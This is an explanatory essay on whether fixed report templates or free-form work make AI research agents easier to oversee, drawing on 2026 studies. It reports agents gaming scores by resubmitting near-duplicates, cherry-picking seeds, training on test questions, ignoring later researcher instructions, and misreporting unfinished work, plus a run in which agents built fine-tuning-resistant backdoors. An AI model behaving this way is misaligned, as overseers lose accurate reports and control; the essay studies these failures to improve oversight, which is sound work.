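# Structured Report Formats and Free-Form Exploration in Overseeable AI Research

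## What can be fixed and what left free when an AI does research?

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports research with little or no human help between steps. It consists of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and a scaffold, the software and instructions that determine which steps the model takes and which tools it has. Once an agent has finished, people have to find out what it did and whether its conclusions hold. This work is called oversight, and people often use other AI systems to help with it.

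One way to make oversight easier is to require a template, a fixed form that research output must fill, such as a checklist or a set of required sections. A schema is a template that a computer can check, and it specifies which fields an output must have and what each may contain. The alternative is to let the agent work and write freely, on the view that fixed forms may weaken its reasoning or narrow what it discovers. People who argue about this often misunderstand each other because "structure" can mean at least four different things.

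### From question to report

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The definition includes agents that only propose ideas and agents that produce a full manuscript, but not a chatbot that a person prompts at every step. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: forming a hypothesis, planning and running experiments, analysing the results, and combining and validating them. Agents can mix these stages. The model writes a plan and some code, the scaffold runs the code and returns the output, and the model reads the output and picks a next step. This loop may repeat many times before the agent writes anything meant for a person.

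For research on AI itself, Epoch AI has drawn up a finer list of over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents by that list. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total, and people at OpenAI still did most of the deciding.

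In a small invented study, a team wants to know whether a training trick reduces false answers. The trick is to add some questions to a model's training data for which the right response is "I don't know". An agent trains one copy of a small model without the trick and one with it, then asks both the same 1,000 factual questions. The ordinary copy gives 620 correct answers and 300 false ones, and declines 80 questions. The copy trained with the trick gives 590 correct answers and 240 false ones, and declines 170 questions.

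The trick cut false answers by a fifth, but it also cut correct answers by 30. Among the questions each copy attempted, the false share fell only from about 33% to 29%. An agent could build an honest-looking report around any one of these numbers, and a reader who saw only that number would be misled.

### Why checking has become the slow part

Checking one study like this takes an afternoon, but there are too many to check easily. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time and is a poor guide to useful output, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range unaided.

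Mathematics is the first field to face a large volume of AI-generated research. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated manuscripts at once. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) treats the release as a checking problem: if results arrive at that rate, either software will check most of them or nothing will, and the software's user will increasingly be another agent.

Two researchers at Purdue University got a similar backlog for $800 a month in subscriptions. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field to work in and told them to make progress and not stop. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the pair could read in a week. After a few weeks there was material for 45 papers, 22 of them in complete draft, and the pair estimate that a full review would take them months.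 They report having checked only part of the material and found no major scientific error in that part. In a survey they cite of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom, 46% of those whose work AI speeds up put over a quarter of the time they save into checking its output.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same forecast for software: if people cannot review code as fast as the company's model Claude generates it, human review becomes the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes the point using the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by conjecture and refutation. Agents have made conjectures easy to produce, but refuting them is still slow because it depends on laboratories, cell cultures and committees. Mathematics partly avoids this problem because a program such as Lean can check a formal proof step by step. Someone must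 still confirm that the formal statement means what the original claim meant, and *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* points out that no algorithm can always detect an unfaithful translation. Its proposed framework therefore keeps people at four fixed decision points.

A report template might make it faster to check an AI's research by making it easier to work out what the agent did, though it cannot shorten physical steps such as growing a cell line. Working out what the agent did is often difficult now. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds AI systems better at producing research-like output than at verifying it, at every stage from ideas to rebuttals. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), readers of agent-written papers cannot easily see how each number was obtained. In a small sample of 24 runnable research systems, Ding and colleagues found that 83% released their code, but only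 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so the same code can give a different result with a different seed.

### Four places to impose structure

**The workflow** is the order of steps, which a team would fix in the scaffold. In the fixed version of the invented study, the agent must state a hypothesis, choose the test questions, train both copies with three different seeds, evaluate them and analyse the results, without going back. In the free version, it gets the question and a budget. It might begin by reading fifty false answers, see that many concern dates, try the trick on dates alone, and then return to the full comparison. The choice between the two depends on whether anyone can know a good sequence of steps before the work begins. If the false answers are mostly about dates, an agent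 following the fixed sequence can't find out until the analysis, when it is too late to change the experiment.

**The format of reasoning and answers** is a narrower choice. A team might require every message from the model to be a set of labelled fields, including one called "effect" that permits only "yes", "no" or "unclear", or it might let the model write paragraphs and reach its verdict at the end. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece influences the next, so the text it writes before an answer (its chain of thought) helps determine that answer. If the "effect" field comes first, the model has to commit to a verdict before it has compared the three counts. This can make its reasoning worse, and researchers call any resulting loss of performance the format tax. The choice of format is largely separate from the order of experiments, since an agent could follow a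 rigid workflow while reasoning in loose prose, or choose its own workflow while reporting in fixed fields.

**The record** is what the agent or its scaffold saves during the research. Suppose the agent makes eleven training runs and bases its report on six. In the fixed version, the scaffold stores the code version, seed, settings and result of all eleven, with a line on why the agent started each. In the free version, the record is whatever notes the agent chose to make and a raw log too long for anybody to read. Software can write much of a fixed record automatically, which takes almost no effort from the agent and doesn't restrict what it explores. But the agent has to supply the reasons for each run itself, and nothing guarantees that they are the real ones.

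The idea predates language models. Ding and colleagues trace it to the Robot Scientist, which automated the cycle of hypothesis and experiment in yeast genetics two decades ago. Systems in that line recorded their hypotheses and where their data came from in machine-readable form, so that people could audit each claim.

Most people who speak of structured reporting mean **the final report**. A fixed report on the training trick would have to give all three counts, the number of runs, the runs left out and the known limits. It might come with an artefact bundle, which links each claim to its code, data and logs. A free report could open with "the trick cuts false answers by a fifth" and never mention the questions that the model declined. But a template written for before-and-after comparisons may have no place for the discovery about dates, which could be the most useful thing in the study.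 Reports also take effort, whatever their form. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate, roughly and without measuring it, that their agents used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) turning results into papers than obtaining the results.

A team can set these four separately. Gusev and Bernal Neira let their agents choose every problem and method but required an agent with no memory of the work to review each result. The four are not fully independent, though, because a rule about the report can also constrain the workflow. If a report template asks what the agent predicted before its first run, the agent has to make a prediction before running anything.

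### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

How much structure a project needs also depends on whether anyone can score the outcome. A research task is outcome-gradable if an automatic score can measure its success. The term comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, who set a team of nine Claude agents a problem of this kind: train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

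(strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's result)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. With a weak model at 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a new method at 75%, the method gains 15 of the 20 possible points, for a score of 0.75. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which had no prescribed workflow, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

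With a score like that, how an agent reached it matters less to an overseer, but it still matters. Some of the agents raised their scores by picking favourable random seeds, and when the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise.

Open-ended research has no such score, because no metric can grade the choice of which hypotheses to consider or the decision to abandon a failed approach and start again. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues therefore used human judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each, and asked the papers' own authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. The sample was very small, the graders knew that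 an AI had written the papers, and developers have since released stronger models. But the grading took experts days of work, and better models will not remove the need for that work.

Research can also be destination-focused or direction-focused, a related distinction. In destination-focused work, the researcher can describe the end state in advance, and oversight mostly means checking whether the agent reached it. In direction-focused work, the researcher follows something that looks odd or promising. The overseer then has to judge the path as well, including the branches the agent didn't take, because one early mistake can invalidate all the work that follows from it. This distinction overlaps with the earlier one but doesn't match it exactly. For example, Anthropic lists tasks that its staff take on as they gain experience, and one in the middle of the range is to investigate why a network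 slows down under heavy load. The destination is a correct diagnosis, but nobody can write a program to score the work without already knowing the answer.

The invented study can be framed as an outcome-gradable task, such as "Get false answers below 250 on these 1,000 questions," or as an open-ended one, such as "Why does this model give false answers?" An agent could meet the first goal perfectly by training a model that declines everything, so the report template should obviously include the number of questions declined. That template is easy to write, but anyone writing one for the open-ended question has to guess what will turn out to matter.

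### A tidy report need not mean a tidy process

Scientists have long used a fixed report format, which the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar criticized in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964). He argued that the usual order (introduction, previous work, methods, results, discussion) misrepresents the thinking behind the research, though he did not dispute the facts that papers report. The format suggests that scientists gather observations with an empty mind and then work out what they mean. Medawar argued that scientists actually start with an expectation, which determines which observations count as relevant and which experiments seem worth doing.

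This rests on a distinction between having an idea and testing it. For Medawar, a hypothesis is a guess, and no logical method can produce one. Testing it follows a strict procedure, in which the researcher deduces what should follow from the hypothesis and checks whether it does. If he is right, tests can have firm rules even though guesses have none, and researchers can be required to write orderly reports without having to work in an orderly way. Medawar's own remedy was also a fixed order, but with the discussion first.

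An agent can fill in the conventional form just as easily. It might try four versions of the training trick, find that one helps with dates, and present that version as its hypothesis from the start. Every number in the report could be correct. But the best of four attempts will often look good by luck, and an overseer who doesn't know about the other three will trust the result too much. To learn about them, the overseer would need a record made during the work.

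### The two concerns

People who favour structure worry about what an agent will leave out if it chooses its own report format. An overseer with a hundred reports, each arranged differently, has to search every one for the number of failed runs and may not notice when it is missing. If every report has a fixed place for that number, the overseer can see a blank at once, and a program can search for blanks. This worry is greater if the agent is careless or has learned that favourable results earn approval.

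People who favour free-form exploration worry that a template is built on guesses, made before the work began, about what will matter. The agent may focus on filling in the fields and stop looking once they are full. Google DeepMind describes a similar tension in generating hypotheses, where agents tuned for caution can drift towards safe, familiar ideas, while agents tuned for originality are more likely to go wrong. A workflow that helps a weak model may also hold back a stronger one. Early scaffolds gave agents detailed instructions for planning and using tools, and often did not carry over to the next generation of models.

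## What goes wrong when research agents report freely?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team has groups of agents do AI safety research and then reads the logs to find out what happened. The team described three of these runs in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* in August 2026, and found that people who look through the logs often get the wrong impression, even when they know the task well.

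### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Each run puts four to six Claude agents on one task, usually for about 16 hours. The agents submit their findings as pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and every finding contains a hypothesis and a result. The scaffold scores each finding on a held-out metric, whose test data the agents don't have, and posts the score on a leaderboard. Agents can read one another's findings and comments. Each run produces a couple of hundred submissions to go through.

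The agents had a two-part form and a score to beat, but they could describe their work in whatever words they liked.

To understand a run, the team mainly uses what it calls check-ins, in which it copies an agent's conversation partway through and asks the copy questions. In one check-in, the team asks what the agent's current goal is and whether it would behave differently if there were no other agents, leaderboard or winner. A judge model compares the answer and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher wanted, and rates the agent from 0 (working purely for the measurement) to 100 (working for the intended outcome).

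In the run on synthetic concepts, the agents had to teach a model that certain things belong together, such as the colour red, dogs and triangles, so that it could fill in the missing members when given only some of them. They were scored on accuracy on unseen data, as long as the model stayed coherent. The check-ins showed that one agent had killed its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had dismissed the public test as uninformative and was tuning directly against the held-out metric, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. The scores had still climbed steadily, and the supervising researcher reported that the run had gone well and that every agent had kept its focus.

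The agent that submitted near-duplicates had noticed that the differences in held-out score among its best settings were mostly noise. Only its highest score counted, so each extra submission gave it another chance at a lucky result. If the score of an unchanged submission varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten tries will average about 1.5 points above the true value, even though the method hasn't improved. The agent admitted this in its check-in and said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. Arcadia Impact doesn't think any of this spoiled the run. It worries more that a researcher who already believes a run went well will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

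Arcadia Impact considers the backdoor run by far the most successful of the three. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains some trigger. The agents had to install one that would survive random fine-tuning (further training on other data) without harming the model's general abilities. The planned metric saturated immediately, so the agents had no score left to raise. They designed harder tests for themselves, improved their methods against those, and eventually found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning doesn't remove. When Arcadia Impact repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new group also decided the metric was saturated and built stronger tests.

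The worst run had no objective measure. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude has "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers adopt Claude's opinions on AI safety by talking to it. This is what *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls a fuzzy task, one that has no clear evaluation criteria and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. Language models scored the drafts. The agents soon discovered that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, and all of them began to resubmit identical drafts, hoping for a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the blog post had barely changed.

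The team tried to intervene. When it asked the agents to try new things, they made slightly larger edits and then went back to resubmitting. When it changed the scoring weights, the agents worked out that half the score now came from a model acting as a debater. They ran debates on local models and concluded that this part of the score was noisy too. The team also gave them a draft that a human researcher was writing, which they submitted and then dropped when it scored badly. The original prompt had told them to maximise the score, and they put that ahead of every later instruction. A longer rerun with a different Claude model and no interventions had much the same result. The team suspects that its own brief was partly to blame, because telling the agents to argue for a fixed conclusion may have suggested that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

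In that rerun, the researcher made the opposite mistake from the one in the concepts run. They had dismissed the whole rerun, but the check-ins showed stretches of real research. One agent restarted with an empty context and, instead of resubmitting its rivals' drafts, began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score. At another point, agents stopped defending their places on the leaderboard and used outside models to test their claims.

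### How far to trust a check-in

Arcadia Impact found check-ins surprisingly effective but warns against relying too heavily on the answers, because an agent can lie. A reader who commented on the post called an answer to a direct question the weakest kind of signal available, because the agent shapes it for the person asking. Asking what the agent would do without a competition also gives it a strong hint. A low rating might describe what the agent was doing before anyone asked, or the question might have partly caused it. The same reader pointed out that the team already had much better evidence in the hundreds of submissions, which record what the agents did.

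This seems right, but the researcher missed the problem even though the submissions were there all along. The check-ins were useful because they showed the team where to look. If an agent admits to farming noise, anyone can confirm it by finding the ten near-identical submissions. A reassuring answer is much less useful because it gives an overseer nothing specific to check.

### When agents stop writing for outsiders

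The agents' descriptions of their own work made it difficult for the team to verify the backdoor run. Arcadia Impact reports that the agents' language "always drifts into incomprehensibility" during a run. It gives a typical example from late in the backdoor run, a submission whose title ends "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". A 2x2 is a common experimental design that tries two ingredients in every combination of on and off. But "keying" and "meta" are names from inside the run, so a reader who hasn't followed it can't tell what the experiment tested.

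Training may make models prone to this. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a mild example of what users call "Claudish", the idiosyncratic style of Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. They define a model's language drift as its average distance from human language:

drift = average over prompts x of Σ H(t | x) · ln( H(t | x) / M(t | x) )

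Here t is a possible response, including its chain of thought, and H and M are its probabilities under human language and under the model. The sum over all possible responses is zero only when H and M match for every response.

Sullivan and Koller then compare two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts, including the reasoning in them, and they prove that this puts a finite limit on drift. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, and they prove that drift from human language then has no upper limit. In their experiments, drift was greater under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning when the task required an ability the model didn't already have. Models trained separately from the same starting model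 and data also developed different language, which could make it hard for one model to monitor another.

They also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and suggest that legible reasoning may therefore reduce performance. This result is weaker than it sounds, because much of it follows from the definition of drift. Suppose people answer a question wrongly one time in ten. A model that errs one time in 10,000 has a drift of about 0.6 from its answers alone, and one that errs one time in a million has about 1.1. Drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even if every sentence of the model's reasoning is plain English. The proof doesn't show how much legibility a model must give up in practice, and Sullivan and Koller say this probably depends on the task.

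Their results are also about drift over the course of training, while Arcadia Impact saw drift within 16 hours, when the agents' weights presumably didn't change. More likely, the agents drifted because they were mostly reading their own notes and one another's. People who work closely together invent shorthand too, but they usually have to explain it to someone else before long.

"Always" may also be too strong. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents that negotiate with one another, measured the wording of their private reasoning and found no linguistic drift across rounds. The agents' phrasing stayed very similar, and the share of new vocabulary fell from about 50% to about 12%. But negotiating is a narrower job than research and may need fewer new names, and word counts can't detect an ordinary word such as "meta" taking on a private meaning. Arcadia Impact reports an impression from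 reading its logs, not a measurement, so it is still unclear how common the problem is.

### Free reporting or a score to chase?

Most of the bad behaviour in these runs looks like a response to the leaderboard. The two-part form did nothing to stop agents from resubmitting the same draft, because they could fill in "hypothesis" and "result" truthfully every time. A stricter form that asked what had changed since the last submission might have made this easier to notice. The answer "nothing" would have appeared repeatedly, and the researcher on the concepts run would probably have seen it. The agents would still have had the leaderboard as a reason to resubmit.

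Telling an agent what the score is for may not be enough either. Another commenter on the Arcadia Impact post asked Claude for an algorithm that redraws images as polygons, and told it that the real goal was to do well on a hidden test set. Claude's last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds, to try to get a better validation score. However, the instructions required 20 submissions, which may have encouraged padding.

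With no official score left to raise, the agents in the backdoor run did better research but still wrote in jargon, so unreadable reporting doesn't depend on score-chasing. The run also complicates any simple case for more structure, because the agents succeeded after abandoning the measure the team had fixed in advance. Freedom over their goals and tests helped them, but nothing in the run suggests they also needed the freedom to write titles nobody else could understand. However, this is one task and one rerun, and the team never ran the same task with and without a leaderboard.

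Larger samples suggest that cheating depends heavily on the task. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) scored 119 existing agent runs from their logs. In one benchmark they covered, agents train small models to do well on a particular test. They flagged 10 of 14 runs for manipulating the evaluation when the test was about calling software functions, but none of 15 when it was a mathematics competition. Their method seems fairly reliable, since it caught 10 of the 11 runs that the benchmark's own auditors had judged to be cheating. When cheating was possible, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly did it by writing training data from the test questions, whereas the GPT models mostly did it by rerunning one recipe with new seeds and keeping the best result.

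Shi and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own results, which may not involve cheating. On two of their benchmarks, the logs hold the true result of each experiment, so the researchers could check what the agents believed. Of the experiments that agents read as improvements, only 16% had beaten the run's previous best in a contest to train a small language model faster, and only 29% had in chip design. In chip design, experiments on which agents gave no verdict beat the previous best about as often (31%). In the training contest, 60% of follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real.

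Noise caused the false reports of improvement, since rerunning an unchanged configuration shifted the result by more than most deliberate changes did. A template with a box for "Did it improve?" would have collected the same false answers. A box for the spread across repeated runs would have been more useful, because an honest entry would have given the reader, and perhaps the agent, a reason to doubt the result.

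Agents sometimes cherry-pick results to raise their scores, and a free-form report lets them hide it. *Beyond fabrication* describes a test called InnovationEval, in which agents made many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Once the evaluators removed selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. A required field for the number of runs wouldn't have removed the temptation to cherry-pick, but omitting or falsifying the number would have been a clear violation that an overseer could look for.

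### Papers that experts could not follow

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no leaderboard and a much more familiar form to fill. They had to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One of the two research questions was whether developers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights. The other asked for an alarm that goes off when TabPFN or a similar model, which makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate after deployment. Claude Opus 4.8 did the work on both. The experts who had set the questions gave these scores:

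| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its prose "dense and heavily hedged" and said this often hid what the agent had done and found. Its terms shifted as the paper went on, and its only figure was a diagram, so he had to keep turning to the appendix. Viet Nguyen found the TabPFN paper "riddled with irrelevant engineering details" and so uniform in tone that he couldn't quickly separate what mattered from noise. He also couldn't work out which detector had produced one of its main tables, because the main text and the appendix described completely different statistical tests. Both reviewers were reading improved versions, which the team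 had asked the agents to write because the first drafts were so inscrutable.

Both experts had already answered the question in their own way and knew that the author was an AI, and either fact may have made them harsher. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two of the study's authors, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon automate AI research. But a reviewer's bias can't explain a main text and an appendix that describe different tests. The team itself spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs.

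Dishonesty doesn't seem to have been the cause either. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations but thought it sometimes overstated them. The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers and tended to answer each objection with another caveat instead of rethinking the research, which probably explains some of the hedging. In its own final review, the agent in the personas run criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

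So a conventional paper format didn't make these papers easy to oversee. It has headings for the method and the limitations, but it doesn't require authors to state in one line which method produced which table. The agents also broke some of the rules they had. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have got them rejected without review.

More capable models may write more clearly. The study has slight evidence for this, since pilot runs without extended reasoning produced much worse prose. But a repeat of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol still had many of the same problems, including misformatted figures and a missing appendix.

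### Spelling out what the report must contain

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried much more specific requirements on a larger scale. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, and nine agents attempted each one. The instructions specified what the agents had to hand in and how an AI judge would assess it. For example, every number in an agent's paper had to trace back to a log, and some tasks required a timestamped plan written before the evaluation or a record of attempted work.

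None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90, the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 reported work the agent hadn't completed. Required files or records were inadequate in 128 submissions. Newer models did much better on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. But even GPT-6 Astra submitted everything required only once.

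The exact pass rate depends on the judge. When *Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 of these submissions with a different model and setup, twice as many passed. It also traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. An overseer who searched the files for such a number would find it and might wrongly conclude that the claim was supported.

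Explicit requirements clearly don't prevent these faults, but they make them much easier to count, because a judge can only mark a plan or a log as missing if somebody asked for it. It also matters who does the checking. In one of these projects, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that the experiments were complete, but took the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned experiments had never started.

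## What does a fixed research package contain, and does it help checkers?

To catch a mistake like Claude Fable 5's missing experiments, a checker has to compare what an agent planned, what its code did and what it reported. This is easier if every study comes as an artefact bundle that keeps all three in known places and links them. Two research teams published formats for such bundles in 2026, along with experiments on how well agents can use or check them. In most of those experiments, the checkers were AI agents.

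### The four layers of an ARA

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose the more detailed format, the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA). They argue that conventional papers leave out the researchers' failed attempts and exact settings, both of which an AI agent needs. To estimate how much is missing, they used PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. It includes experts' lists of 8,921 requirements for faithfully reproducing 23 papers. A language model checked the papers against these lists and rated only 45% of the requirements as fully specified.

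An ARA replaces the paper with a folder of plain-text files. A short index at the front lets an agent open only the files it needs. The rest of the folder has four layers.

The logic layer contains the problem, the claims, a plan for testing each claim, and the earlier work the study builds on. The plans can predict that one method will beat another, but they cannot include exact results. The code layer contains either the few modules that implement the new idea or, if the engineering is the contribution, the whole codebase with an index. It also lists every setting and the reason for it.

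The exploration graph records what the researchers tried, including failures and changes of direction. Each entry is a question, a decision, an experiment, a dead end or a pivot, and the entries form a branching tree. A dead-end entry must give the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. In the invented study of the "I don't know" training trick, the graph would include the five training runs that the agent left out of its report, along with the discovery about dates.

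The evidence layer contains the exact results and the logs. Keeping results separate from plans lets a checker give an agent the logic and code while withholding the evidence. The agent then has no results to copy, so it has to rerun the experiment.

Liu and colleagues wrote a compiler, a set of instructions that lets a coding agent convert an existing paper and its code into an ARA. They also built a record keeper that fills in the folder during the research.

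### One claim and its three checks

Suppose the agent in the invented study compares the two copies of the model with three different seeds, asking 1,000 questions each time.

| Seed | False answers, ordinary training | False answers, with the trick | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 240 | 20% |
| 2 | 295 | 250 | 15% |
| 3 | 305 | 263 | 14% |
| Mean | 300 | 251 | 16% |

The agent wrote its claim after the first seed and never updated it, so its entry in the logic layer looks like this:

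| Field | Entry for claim C02 |
|---|---|
| Statement | Adding "I don't know" examples to the training data cuts false answers by 20%. |
| Conditions | The small test model; 1,000 factual questions; mean of three seeds. |
| Falsification criterion | The mean number of false answers does not fall. |
| Status | Supported |
| Proof | Experiment E03 |

The proof field links to E03, a plan in the logic layer, which links to the results in the evidence layer. A reader who follows these links can see that the claim is wrong, because the mean reduction is 16%.

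Liu and colleagues propose a check called the Seal, which has three levels. At Level 1, a script checks within seconds that the required files exist, that every required field is filled in and that every reference points to an existing entry. C02 passes because its fields are full, E03 exists, and E03's entry lists C02 as the claim it tests. The check is crude, but none of the 30 ARAs that the team compiled passed at the first attempt, mostly because of missing fields and references to entries that didn't exist. All passed within three rounds of corrections.

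At Level 2, a language model called the Rigor Auditor reads the package without running any code and scores six aspects of its argument from 1 to 5. It looks for the evidence that each kind of claim needs. A causal claim needs an experiment that isolates the cause, and a general claim needs tests under varied conditions. For C02, the auditor should check whether the ordinary copy was trained on equally many extra examples, because extra training alone might explain the difference. It should also flag that the falsification criterion is much weaker than the statement, since even a 1% reduction would satisfy it. It might catch the wrong percentage by comparing the statement with the table, but this isn't guaranteed.

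At Level 3, a coding agent receives the logic and code without the evidence and runs small versions of the main experiments. It checks only whether each effect goes in the claimed direction. It might train on a tenth of the data, find fewer false answers with the trick, and mark C02 as reproduced. The trick does reduce false answers, so the verdict is right about the direction, but the 20% figure could still pass all three levels.

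Liu and colleagues tested the Rigor Auditor by planting five faults in each of 23 packages. The auditor found 95 of the 115 faults. It caught every claim that cited a non-existent experiment, had an inflated scope, or recommended an approach recorded as a dead end. It also caught 21 of 23 missing falsification criteria, but only 5 of 23 experiments that pointed to a non-existent claim.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the Level 1 script should already catch three of the five types of fault, which involve missing criteria or references that lead nowhere. The other two types need some judgement, and the auditor found all 46 of those faults. But the team counted only whether it found the planted faults, so false alarms didn't affect the score. The auditor was much worse at grading than at finding faults. Each of the 23 packages had five planted faults, but in 17 of them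 the auditor rounded its average up just enough to reach "accept". Liu and colleagues conclude that a language model should list the problems and a fixed rule should calculate the grade.

### Turning a claim into a test

A program can catch the mistake in C02 if someone specifies which numbers the claim is about. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) adds such a check to the ARA format with a tool called ARATest, which needs two more fields in each claim entry. (Jiachen Liu is also the first author of the ARA paper.) "Kind" selects one of a few standard tests, such as "A beats B on every named dataset" or "this ratio has the stated value". "Domain" identifies the table cells to compare, the cases that count and the rounding rule.

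For C02, the kind would be a numeric constraint, and the domain would include the two columns of false answers, the three seeds and the stated 20%. The program calculates a reduction of 16.3%, which is outside the range that rounds to 20%, and reports a violation. It saves the verdict with the numbers that determined it, so anyone can repeat the calculation without the rest of the package.

ARATest has three verdicts. If a claim must be true in every case, one failing case makes it "violated". If no case fails but the program can't decide at least one of them, the verdict is "inconclusive". The claim "holds" only if every case passes. For two table values a and b, the program can't decide when

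|a − b| < u / 2

where u is the larger of the units in their last printed digits. This allows for rounding but isn't a test of statistical significance, so a claim can hold on a difference that is entirely noise.

Fixing the cases in advance also protects true claims. One paper in the test collection claims that, on four named datasets, one measure predicts a model's accuracy on unusual images better than the standard measure does. The comparison reverses sharply on a fifth dataset, which the claim excludes. A checker that tested every row of the table would call the claim false. ARATest reports that the claim holds and marks the fifth dataset as a documented boundary.

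He and colleagues tried the tool on 243 claims from 33 existing ARAs. One AI agent wrote the two extra fields, and another judged whether they were faithful to the claim. Only 54 claims got a faithful test that the program could connect to the evidence. Of these, 32 held, 8 were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Most of the other 189 need another method, because they are theorems, explanations of mechanisms or similar. The team designed the standard tests while looking at these claims, so coverage of new papers might well be lower.

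Two of the eight violations were errors in published papers, and their authors have confirmed both. In one paper, the text lists a method as training 8.4 times faster than its rival, but the training times in the table are 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. Readers could easily miss the discrepancy because the table doesn't include the ratio.

Another four violations came from the packages themselves. In one, the compiler had swapped the headers of two columns, and in two more it had turned a hedged claim into a strict one. The format may encourage the second mistake, because Liu and colleagues want ARA text to leave out hedges. They also recorded their own project as an ARA, which includes the claim that the compiler converts papers "without information loss". The claim is marked "supported" and would be falsified if agents' accuracy in answering questions dropped by more than 5%. Accuracy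 is averaged over hundreds of questions, so a swapped header may not lower it that much.

He and colleagues also changed numbers in the tables of two packages to create 553 faults. ARATest detected all of them, while a language model given the same claims and numbers detected 342. The same model with a calculator detected 319, but rarely used it. None of the three methods raised a false alarm on the 19 valid controls. ARATest was nine to ten times faster than the model, and it always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. Over five attempts, the model without a calculator gave a consistent verdict in 396 of 504 cases.

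The gap is smaller if the overseer only wants to know whether the claim is wrong. In 127 of its 211 misses, the model without a calculator correctly rejected the claim but cited a contradiction other than the planted one. More importantly, the test did not cover whether the "kind" and "domain" fields matched the claim, which is the difficult part. When He and colleagues tried a smaller set of standard tests, the AI reviewer accepted only 18 of 24 declarations. It rejected some because they changed the claim, for example by replacing a stated ratio with "greater than".

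ARATest can also apply the same test to new results by having an agent rerun a study's code. In six such tests on two papers, four claims held and two were inconclusive. One of the inconclusive tests showed that a paper's released code uses a different setting from the one in its text, which changes the main result by about four percentage points. But when the team let agents run a longer series of experiments without human review, only 7 of 60 scheduled runs produced complete reports. Checking claims against new results is not yet quick and reliable in the way that checking them against stored results is.

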